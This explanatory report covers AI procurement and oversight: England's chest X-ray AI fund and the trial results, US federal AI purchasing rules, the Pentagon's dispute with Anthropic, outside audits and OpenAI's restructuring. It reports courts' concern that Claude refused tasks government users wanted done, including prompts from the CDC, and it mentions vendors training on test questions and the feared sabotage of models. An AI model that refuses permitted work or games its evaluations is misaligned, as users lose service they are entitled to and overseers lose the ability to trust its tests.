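The American rural health fund is too new to judge, but England has a similar scheme with a longer record. In June 2023 the British government announced the £21 million AI Diagnostic Fund to put AI that reads chest scans into hospitals before winter. Three months later the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and devices are worth using, said hospitals checking GPs' patients for lung cancer should use such software only in research. The purchases went ahead, though many hospitals took far longer than planned to start using the tools.

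### What the money bought

The money went to imaging networks, in which regional groups of NHS trusts (the public bodies that run hospitals) coordinate scanning. NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund* describes the aim as speeding up the use of "the most promising" tools, with priority for software that analyses chest X-rays. Twelve networks eventually took part, with 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts. NHS Cheshire and Merseyside's *Diagnostic services in Cheshire and Merseyside win funding* reports an award of up to £1.2 million for nine trusts, or about £133,000 each.

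The fund's entry test was loose. Networks could bid for any AI diagnostic tool that offered value for money, according to IET's *AI to be deployed more widely across the NHS*. Suppliers had to qualify for a national purchasing list by showing that they met medical device and cybersecurity rules and could install their product at several sites. These checks exclude illegal or insecure products but don't show that a product helps patients. Each network then ran its own competition, in which quality counted for 40 to 80 per cent of the score and price for 20 to 50 per cent.

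One funding condition did require evidence. NHS England released the money only after a network had supplied figures on how its chest service performed before AI, such as how long reports took. Trusts then had to supply similar figures at intervals after installation. Tying the money to the earlier figures was sensible, because a network could not lose money by reporting a bad result for software it had not yet installed. But NHS England had less leverage over the later figures, which would show whether the AI worked.

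The condition probably led to measurement that would not otherwise have happened. One programme manager told researchers, "We wouldn't normally do any analysis in such great detail." The quality of the measurement was uneven. Many trusts had no analyst to do the work, and several returns left out cancer diagnoses because hospitals kept those records in a separate system.

It is harder to say how much adoption the fund caused. Katharine Halliday, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, said that funding had been "a major barrier" to diagnostic AI (Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR response to the announcement of an AI Diagnostics Fund*), but the college was not neutral, because it had been lobbying for such a fund. Some hospitals were also already using the software. About half of England's imaging networks received nothing, so comparing them with the funded networks would help show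 the fund's effect.

### The case for speed

Steve Barclay, then health secretary, argued in Digital Health's *Health secretary new funding for AI can help rejuvenate the NHS* (2023) that the NHS should go "much further and faster" with AI, provided it was properly regulated and safely deployed. The winter deadline was meant to prepare hospitals for their busiest season.

There were good medical reasons to hurry. Lung cancer kills more people in Britain than any other cancer, and in 2018 doctors diagnosed more than 65 per cent of cases at the two most advanced stages. Radiologists are scarce, so some patients wait a long time for someone to read their X-ray. The software also worked alongside a human reader who made the final decision, which limits the harm from a bad tool but does not remove it. A false alarm sends a healthy person for a CT scan, a more detailed kind of X-ray, and the NHS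 is short of CT scanners too.

### What NICE found

In *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays* (28 September 2023), NICE assessed 14 products for reading chest X-rays in adults referred by their GP. Its committee reported that 10 of them had no relevant studies. The 11 studies of the other four all used old images, and many were small. None tested what the NHS intended, which was for a radiologist to use the software on X-rays requested by GPs.

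GPs usually order X-rays to rule cancer out, whereas patients already in hospital are more likely to be seriously ill, with disease that is easier to see. Software that does well on hospital patients' X-rays may therefore do worse on those of GPs' patients. Software for reading mammograms had failed in a similar way when it moved from selected images to ordinary clinics.

The committee also wanted to know whether the software saved time. Two studies had timed radiologists, and neither suggested that they worked faster with it. No study had measured the time to a CT scan or a diagnosis, or how often the software failed to read an image. Clinical experts pointed out that nobody had set a minimum standard for AI like the one junior doctors must reach before they may report chest X-rays.

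NICE considered letting hospitals adopt the software while they gathered evidence, but could not tell whether the benefits would outweigh the risks. It therefore recommended using the software only in research, paid for by companies, research budgets or "non-core NHS funding". Hospitals already using it could continue if they did so as part of a proper evaluation and a clinician also reviewed every X-ray. NICE asked these hospitals to collect data on accuracy, reporting times, costs and the number of people sent for CT scans.

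NICE published this advice after ministers had announced the fund but about two months before networks were due to sign contracts, so there was still time to change the terms. The two decisions can be formally reconciled, since a one-off fund arguably counts as non-core money and NICE now lists the fund among the initiatives that should fill the gaps in the evidence. But the fund's hospitals used the software in routine care and reported figures on it, which is close to the arrangement NICE had considered and rejected. Part of the spending fell outside NICE's advice because some networks also wanted the software for other tasks, such as spotting misplaced feeding tubes.

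### Why hospitals were late

A team led by University College London, including Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, followed the programme from early 2024. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* draws on their 51 interviews, 57 observed meetings and other activities, and 166 documents. The study covered 10 of the 12 networks and looked more closely at six trusts in three of them. One of the two missing networks had joined late and the other was having serious difficulties, so the findings may understate the problems.

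| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied most closely |
| First use with patients | December 2023 | Spring 2024 |
| Trusts using the tools | All 66 soon afterwards | 24 by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025 |

Contracting took four to ten months longer than planned, according to Digital Health's *It’s harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* (2025). Eighteen months after the intended start, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools.

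Each trust had to connect the software to its own systems for storing and reporting scans, and neighbouring trusts often used different ones. Staff also had to write safety documents, get them approved and train everyone who would see the AI's results. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, found that there was no extra money for this staff time. Trusts commonly trained a few "super users" who then taught their colleagues, but did not set aside time for the training. One radiographer had not found the online training and said that people "need to have the allocated time to do it".

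A few trusts had a dedicated project manager, and staff there thought this made a large difference. Elsewhere, radiologists and radiographers ran the project on top of their normal jobs. The researchers warned that this could lengthen the queue of unread scans, the problem the fund was supposed to solve.

### Useful and wasted delay

A delay protects patients if someone uses the time to check for possible failures. Several trusts ran the software in "shadow mode", processing real scans without letting the results affect care. This pre-deployment testing in the hospital's own conditions can reveal scans that never reach the software or results that never come back. Hospitals also need time to adjust how suspicious an area of the lung must look before the software marks it, because too low a threshold would send more patients for CT scans than the service could handle.

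Safety reviews found at least one hazard. One site's computer system could not restrict the AI's results to individual staff who had completed the training. The hospital decided to keep a formal training log, and recognised that this would be much harder to manage in an emergency department, where many more people view scans. A team rushing to meet a winter deadline could easily have missed the hazard.

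Other delays did little for patients. Trusts often refused to accept one another's safety paperwork, so staff rewrote it on each trust's own template and then waited for a committee that met infrequently. One radiologist who led a network complained that after all the committees "there's no change to actually what we're doing". A check may be worth making even if it changes nothing, but it is less valuable when a nearby hospital has just made the same one. One trust saved time without dropping the check by bringing its clinical safety officer into an extended project meeting to go through the hazards.

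Disputes with losing suppliers also took up time. Sixteen companies had bid and the networks chose only two. Every network received queries, and some faced legal challenges. The right to challenge a public contract helps keep purchasing honest, but most of the safety work came after the contract, so the four to ten months lost in contracting probably did little to protect patients. The researchers suggested that the NHS consider buying such tools nationally, which would replace a dozen competitions with one. A national benchmark of the kind NICE's experts wanted would also help, since some of the people scoring the bids doubted that they could tell the products apart.

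The contracts created pressure to hurry because they lasted only two years. One network signed in March 2024 and began using its tool between September and December. If the two years ran from signing, the network had used up between a quarter and three eighths of its contract by then. A network lead worried about "squandering the opportunity". Even so, trusts generally missed the deadline and finished their checks. The deadline would have been more dangerous if NHS England had strictly enforced it.

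### What a randomised trial found

NHS England and a cancer charity had also been funding a proper trial, LungIMPACT, according to its entry in ISRCTN (2023), a public registry of medical studies. The researchers registered the trial in March 2023, three months before the government announced the fund.

Woznitza, Smith and colleagues reported the results in March 2026 in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. They analysed 93,326 X-rays that GPs had requested at five trusts. The software examined X-rays throughout the trial, but it moved suspicious ones to the front of the radiologists' queue only on randomly chosen days.

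| Median time from X-ray | Prioritisation off | Prioritisation on |
|---|---|---|
| To the radiologist's report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference is too large to put down to chance. The result for CT scans is fairly precise, but only 558 people had lung cancer, so the trial can't rule out that the time to diagnosis rose or fell by about a sixth. There was no sign that doctors found cancers at an earlier stage.

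Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, explained the result in Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*: "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." Saving 13 hours on a report makes little difference to a patient who then waits weeks for a scan. NHS guidance says a patient with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours, but only 477 of the trial's 13,347 CT scans happened that quickly. Members of the same team had better results without AI in an earlier, smaller study. Radiographers read each X-ray immediately and sent suspicious cases for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

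Woznitza and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not use AI to reorder the queue for GPs' patients. Eight of the ten networks in the London team's evaluation had planned to use it for prioritisation. NICE had thought this might be the software's most valuable use but asked for evidence first, and that decision looks sound.

The software was available in both groups, so the trial did not test whether AI helps as a second check. Its results still give some reason for hope about that use.

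| Judgement of the X-ray | Cancers later diagnosed | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist and AI both abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Radiologist abnormal, AI normal | 22 | 50 |
| Radiologist normal, AI abnormal | 53 | 106 |
| Both normal | 33 | 177 |

In 53 cases, almost a tenth of the cancers, the AI marked something on an X-ray that the radiologist reported as normal. Some of those patients might have been diagnosed earlier if someone had followed up the mark. But the AI may have marked something unrelated to the cancer, and following up every mark would be expensive. The AI and the radiologist disagreed on 30 per cent of all X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and recommended some action in 4,994, or 19 per cent. The paper's summary gives a higher figure, 6,750, which includes 1,756 cases that nobody reviewed. Among the disputed X-rays, the AI wrongly reported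 more than four lung nodules for every real one it found. Its overall record must be better, because these figures exclude X-rays on which it agreed with the radiologist.

### Expansion after the trial

Eleven weeks after the trial's results came out, the government announced another £20 million to bring chest X-ray AI to every trust in England by 2029. Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026) reports that half of trusts already had the tools, which had helped assess more than four million patients. The government expected faster reports to help more people start cancer treatment within 62 days of referral.

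Its evidence was "early data" in which radiologists took an average of four days to analyse scans, compared with eight days previously for the most complex cases. That may not be a like-for-like comparison. Even if it is, the AI may not explain the improvement, because Ramsay and colleagues found that some networks had already cut their backlogs and reporting times before switching it on, through changes such as reorganising who read the scans. The trial also gives a good reason to doubt that faster reports will lead to faster treatment. The expansion is easier to defend if hospitals use the software as a second reader, but that use still needs its own trial.

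The same announcement included £8.1 million to test six other technologies at 12 trusts and a GP partnership. The studies will measure effects on patients and productivity, and the NHS will spread the tools that prove effective. The government said the X-ray tools had followed the same path, although their rollout came before the trial results.

### The £100 million competition

The government's next scheme pays British AI companies rather than hospitals. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) describes the £100 million programme, whose first four contests opened on 31 August 2026. One contest is for AI that can automate the NHS's work, coordinate care and support decisions. The others concern defence, cheaper computing, and the security of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

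The Treasury argues that small firms with good ideas fail to win public contracts because they lack the turnover, cash reserves or track record of larger rivals. The programme can therefore pay them in advance, and they keep the intellectual property so they can sell their products elsewhere. Ministers also want more of the money and jobs from AI to stay in Britain. Since the state already spends billions on products and services each year, it can become a new firm's first important customer at little extra cost.

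The 2023 fund bought products that already met medical device rules, while the competition is for earlier-stage technology that has moved beyond early research but is still unproven. The government is therefore paying for testing as well as technology, and the rigour of that testing will depend on each project's contract.

Dropping the financial barriers would do little to reduce safety, because a firm's track record is a better guide to whether its software works than its finances, which are almost no guide at all. Ramsay and colleagues found that close cooperation between hospital staff and suppliers mattered most when the supplier had never connected its product to NHS systems. Paying in advance, however, gives up the leverage that NHS England had when it withheld money until networks supplied their figures. The government could keep some of that leverage by withholding part of the payment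 until the firm completes an independent evaluation, then releasing it whatever the result. Independence is especially important here because a government that wants British firms to succeed has a reason to interpret a weak pilot's results generously.

The contest on AI agents funds safety more directly. Firms will work with the National Cyber Security Centre to develop ways to test agents and manage their risks. A winning company can sell its tests, which is unusual for a safety practice.

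## Government buying rules and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Britain's new AI competition leaves the rigour of testing to each contract, whereas the US government has general rules for the AI its agencies use. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, and within a year the Pentagon was in a dispute over such systems with Anthropic, a leading AI company. Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the Pentagon could use its models, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk.

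### What civilian agencies must do

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), also known as M-25-21, reserves its strictest rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Diagnosing patients, judging applications for public housing, identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants count as high-impact unless an official explains in writing why a particular use does not. A system can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

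An agency must test a high-impact system before deploying it. If the seller won't share its code or data, the agency can test the system by asking it questions and checking the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the expected benefit, the quality of the data, the cost and the possible harm to privacy and civil rights. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. After launch, the agency must monitor the system and train the staff who operate it. Where appropriate, people harmed by a decision must be able to get a prompt human review and appeal.

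Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were meeting these requirements, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. Few of the funders described so far have required such restraint. The review is the weakest part because the reviewer works for the agency that wants the system. It falls short of an independent evaluation, but it is better than having developers assess their own work.

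Pilots are exempt if they are small, short and approved by the agency's chief AI officer. People should be able to opt out of them where possible. The exemption is sensible because some harms show up only in use, but OMB set no maximum size or length for a pilot.

The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after concluding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and review it every year. The agency must publish a summary of its waivers or state that it has none. Publicity should discourage careless waivers, but the officer who grants them must also promote AI. A list of waivers also doesn't show whether the tests an agency ran were any good.

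M-25-22 requires agencies to bring legal, privacy, civil liberties and technical staff together when they plan a purchase, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy*. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and sellers struggle to tell when in a purchase they should assess the risks. The timing matters because a buyer has the most leverage before it signs. Much of OMB's advice on contracts in M-25-21 is optional. For example, OMB encourages agencies to keep testing a product after buying it and to check that the seller has not trained the system on the test questions. Training on them would be a modern form of the cheating alleged against eClinicalWorks.

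### The two limits Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

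By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which roughly means using weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

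In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. This is good evidence that a buyer's terms can loosen a company's usage limits, because Anthropic made the concession in direct response to the demand.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the term. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk or obtain Claude without Anthropic's limits on its use under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

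The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, sent Amodei new contract wording and said the two sides were "very close".

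The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who should set the limits.

### The Pentagon's case

Voters can remove a president who misuses weapons or surveillance, but not a company's executives. If a supplier can forbid what the law permits, it sets a small part of military policy, and another supplier may set it differently. The appeals court majority accepted this argument, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

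The appeals court judges also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and the majority noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks that government users wanted done. In one 2025 instance, the ordinary commercial version rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

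Michael also said that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander could hardly wait for a supplier's approval during an attack. But the worry about shutdowns is a better argument against refusals built into the model than against the two contract limits, because a contract term cannot stop the software from running.

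### Anthropic's case

Anthropic said it was describing what its product could safely do. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The company thought Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

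When a company declines to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe, the buyer can still buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The two limits had been in place for two years without apparent trouble. In that time the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" at the February meeting.

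Anthropic's argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. As Claude's developer, Anthropic is well placed to help answer the technical question of whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. But how far the government may go in assembling data about its own citizens is mostly a political question, and a software company has no special authority on it. Anthropic could still decline to take part in surveillance, but its technical knowledge gives others less reason to accept its answer.

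### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because an "adversary" might sabotage them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) grants a similar power but defines the risk more broadly, as sabotage or manipulation by any person. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company must challenge an exclusion under the 2018 law in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). Anthropic therefore sued there, and it challenged the other measures in a San Francisco district court.

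On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, written one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

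Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government produced no evidence that it can. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

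Lin also held that the 2010 law is aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had disagreed openly about a contract. The Pentagon's own rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The law also requires the Pentagon to explain to Congress which milder measures it had considered, but it did not do so.

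On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

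Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao had stressed that AI models are unpredictable, and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). That description is fair, but it applies equally to the models of Anthropic's competitors. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model.

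Both rulings can stand because they concern different orders under different laws, and neither court has to follow the other. The Pentagon can use the 2018 law to keep Claude out of its own systems, but it cannot rely on the designation under the 2010 law or enforce Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

The courts disagree about the government's motive, and the evidence fits a mixture of the two motives they found. Hegseth first threatened the label over a contract term, which supports the majority's finding. But his announcement and Michael's memo then dwelt on Anthropic's public stance, which supports Lin's.

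Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Weinger reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling.

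### Choosing another supplier and punishing one

Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes. The government's other measures went progressively further than that.

| Measure | What it covered | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Buying from someone else | The Pentagon's own purchases | Nobody disputed it |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law | Claude in Pentagon systems, including through contractors | Appeals court upheld it; Anthropic wants a rehearing |
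| Designation under the 2010 law | Purchases for national security systems | District court struck it down |
| Trump's order to agencies | All federal use, including civilian | District court blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military | District court struck it down |

A buyer sometimes has good reason to restrict what its contractors use. If the Pentagon only stopped buying Claude directly, a contractor could still build it into a military system, so a rule about subcontractors may be necessary. This doesn't justify barring a contractor from using Claude in its civilian business, and the government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's order to do so.

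The wider measures also raised the cost of refusing. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic estimated that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $2 billion would be at least 20 times the contract's yearly value. Many companies could afford to lose the contract over a safety limit, but far fewer could afford to lose billions in revenue.

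The estimate is Anthropic's own, made for a lawsuit, and nobody saw the full effect because Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation rose afterwards. Still, Anthropic suffered some early damage. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

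A label can also discourage business that remains legal. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers told Lin the 2010 designation would let contractors use Claude for non-military work, and even as a tool for writing military software. The restriction they described was much narrower than the one Hegseth announced. Yet after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). For a contractor that depends on the Pentagon, dropping Claude may be cheaper than working out where it is allowed.

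### What competitors accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost business to a direct competitor. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but as individuals and not for their companies.

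OpenAI's deal does not show that the Pentagon's pressure made the company loosen its limits. Showing that would require comparing the terms OpenAI offered before the dispute with those it signed. However, every company can see from Hegseth's January order what the Pentagon expects in a new contract.

One company's restraint achieves less when it has competitors. If another firm supplies a similar model without the limits, the military can do the same things with different software. Anthropic's refusal would then protect its principles and perhaps its reputation, but it would protect the public only if the replacement were more reliable or came with comparable restrictions. A limit set by Congress in law would apply to every supplier, and it would also address the Pentagon's objection that unelected executives were making policy.

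### Requiring outside audits

A buyer can also ask an independent auditor to check a company's safety claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments make such audits a condition of purchase, with the strongest requirements in areas such as health and defence. Auditors would get secure access to confidential information and examine the whole company, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

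The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first, which matches the best current practice, relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second gives the auditor more access to confidential information and relies less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach it soon. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

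The economic case for the proposal is good because safety evaluations are a public good that buyers acting alone tend to underfund. A large government buyer could help by requiring an audit and sharing the main findings with other buyers. An auditor could also learn much more than an agency that can only query a finished model.

Before the Pentagon dispute, an independent auditor could have checked whether Anthropic was able to alter an installed model, instead of leaving the question to the official negotiating the contract. But only an audit at the fourth level could rule out the deliberate deception that the Pentagon said it feared. For now, the Pentagon would have to rely mostly on its own tests of each new version to guard against that.

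Qualified auditors are scarce. If every agency demanded an audit next year, many companies would probably get a superficial one, which would be worse than no audit if officials then stopped doing their own tests. The cost would also be hardest on small firms, which Britain's competition is trying to bring into public contracts. It would make sense to require audits first for a few purchases where mistakes could kill people, then for more as the number of auditors grows.

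A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, so Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms, disclosure of financial ties and other ways of funding audits. An agency could choose the auditor itself and add the fee to the price of the contract. The agency could also require a completed audit rather than a perfect result, so that the company has less reason to game it, and then decide whether any faults found matter for the intended use.

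Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to lapse when the assumptions behind it stop being true, for example after a major change to the model. A contract could require a new review before such a change reaches users. NEDA's chatbot had no such review when its supplier upgraded it.

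## Investors' conditions and OpenAI's restructuring

An investor owns part of a company and can influence everything it makes, whereas a government buyer's terms mostly cover the AI it buys. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to a deal that made $20 billion for OpenAI conditional on OpenAI changing how it shared its profits. OpenAI made the change that October. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have opposed it, but they let it go ahead in return for safety commitments.

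### How investors can influence safety

An investor can pay in instalments and release the next one only if the company meets a condition. The investor can take a seat on the board, which hires and fires the chief executive. It can accept a limit on its returns, which reduces what it gains from a risky success. It can also demand information, and a company that sells shares to the public must by law disclose its main risks.

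Investors can also weaken a board's legal control over a company by offering its staff jobs elsewhere. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, citing a lack of candour rather than a particular safety failure. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

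### The profit cap and SoftBank's condition

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Investors in the subsidiary were entitled only to a share of its profits. Any profit above 100 times the value of their original holding would go to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

In principle, a cap like this makes investors more cautious. Suppose a careful plan would return 80 times an investor's money, while a hasty one has an even chance of returning 200 times or nothing. Without a cap, the hasty plan returns 100 times the investment on average, so the investor prefers it. A cap of 100 times reduces that average to 50, so the investor prefers the careful plan. But if the careful plan returns 8 times and the hasty one has an even chance of returning 20 times or nothing, the investor prefers the hasty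 plan with or without the cap. OpenAI's cap could therefore restrain only investors who thought a return of more than 100 times was possible.

SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes a deal worth up to $40 billion, of which SoftBank planned to pass $10 billion on to other investors. The first $10 billion was due in April. The second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year (or early 2026 in some circumstances), and $10 billion otherwise. An economic waterfall is a company's rules for who gets its profits, in what order and up to what limit.

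OpenAI wanted to restructure before SoftBank made it a condition of investment. Delaware had begun reviewing the company's plans in October 2024, after news of them emerged. SoftBank's condition added a deadline and put money at stake. In a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published in May, Altman wrote that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought the cap on profits had suited a world with one dominant AI developer, but not one with many.

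The published condition covered profits but not safety or control of the company. OpenAI had also planned at first to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but dropped that part of the plan after talks with the two attorneys general. SoftBank still paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Two months later it agreed to invest another $30 billion, subject only to "customary closing conditions" (SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026)). This is good evidence that OpenAI could raise the money without ending nonprofit control. But investors may have accepted that control because they did not expect the nonprofit to use its powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory"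 because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26 per cent of the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent, and other investors and current and former staff owned the remaining 47 per cent. OpenAI's *Our structure* valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

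These shares give the Foundation a great deal of money for charitable work, but also a reason to avoid delaying releases. If halting a release cut the company's value by 1 per cent, the Foundation would lose $1.3 billion on paper.

### What the attorneys general secured

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the restructuring. SoftBank's deadline probably strengthened their position, because a long court fight could have made OpenAI miss it and lose $20 billion.

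| Term | Who sought it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares in place of capped profits | OpenAI, with $20 billion of the SoftBank deal depending on a change to profit-sharing | Adopted |
| An end to the nonprofit's oversight | OpenAI, in its first plan | Dropped |
| Directors consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security | Attorneys general | Adopted |
| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release | The committee already had this power, and the attorneys general had it confirmed | Kept |
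| The committee's chair stays off the company's board | Attorneys general | Adopted |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | Attorneys general | Appointed in September 2026 |

The third term, the most ambitious, bars OpenAI's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues, whereas directors of an ordinary company may weigh safety against profit. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The mission is broad enough that a director could argue a faster release serves it.

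The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives OpenAI's safety committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power.

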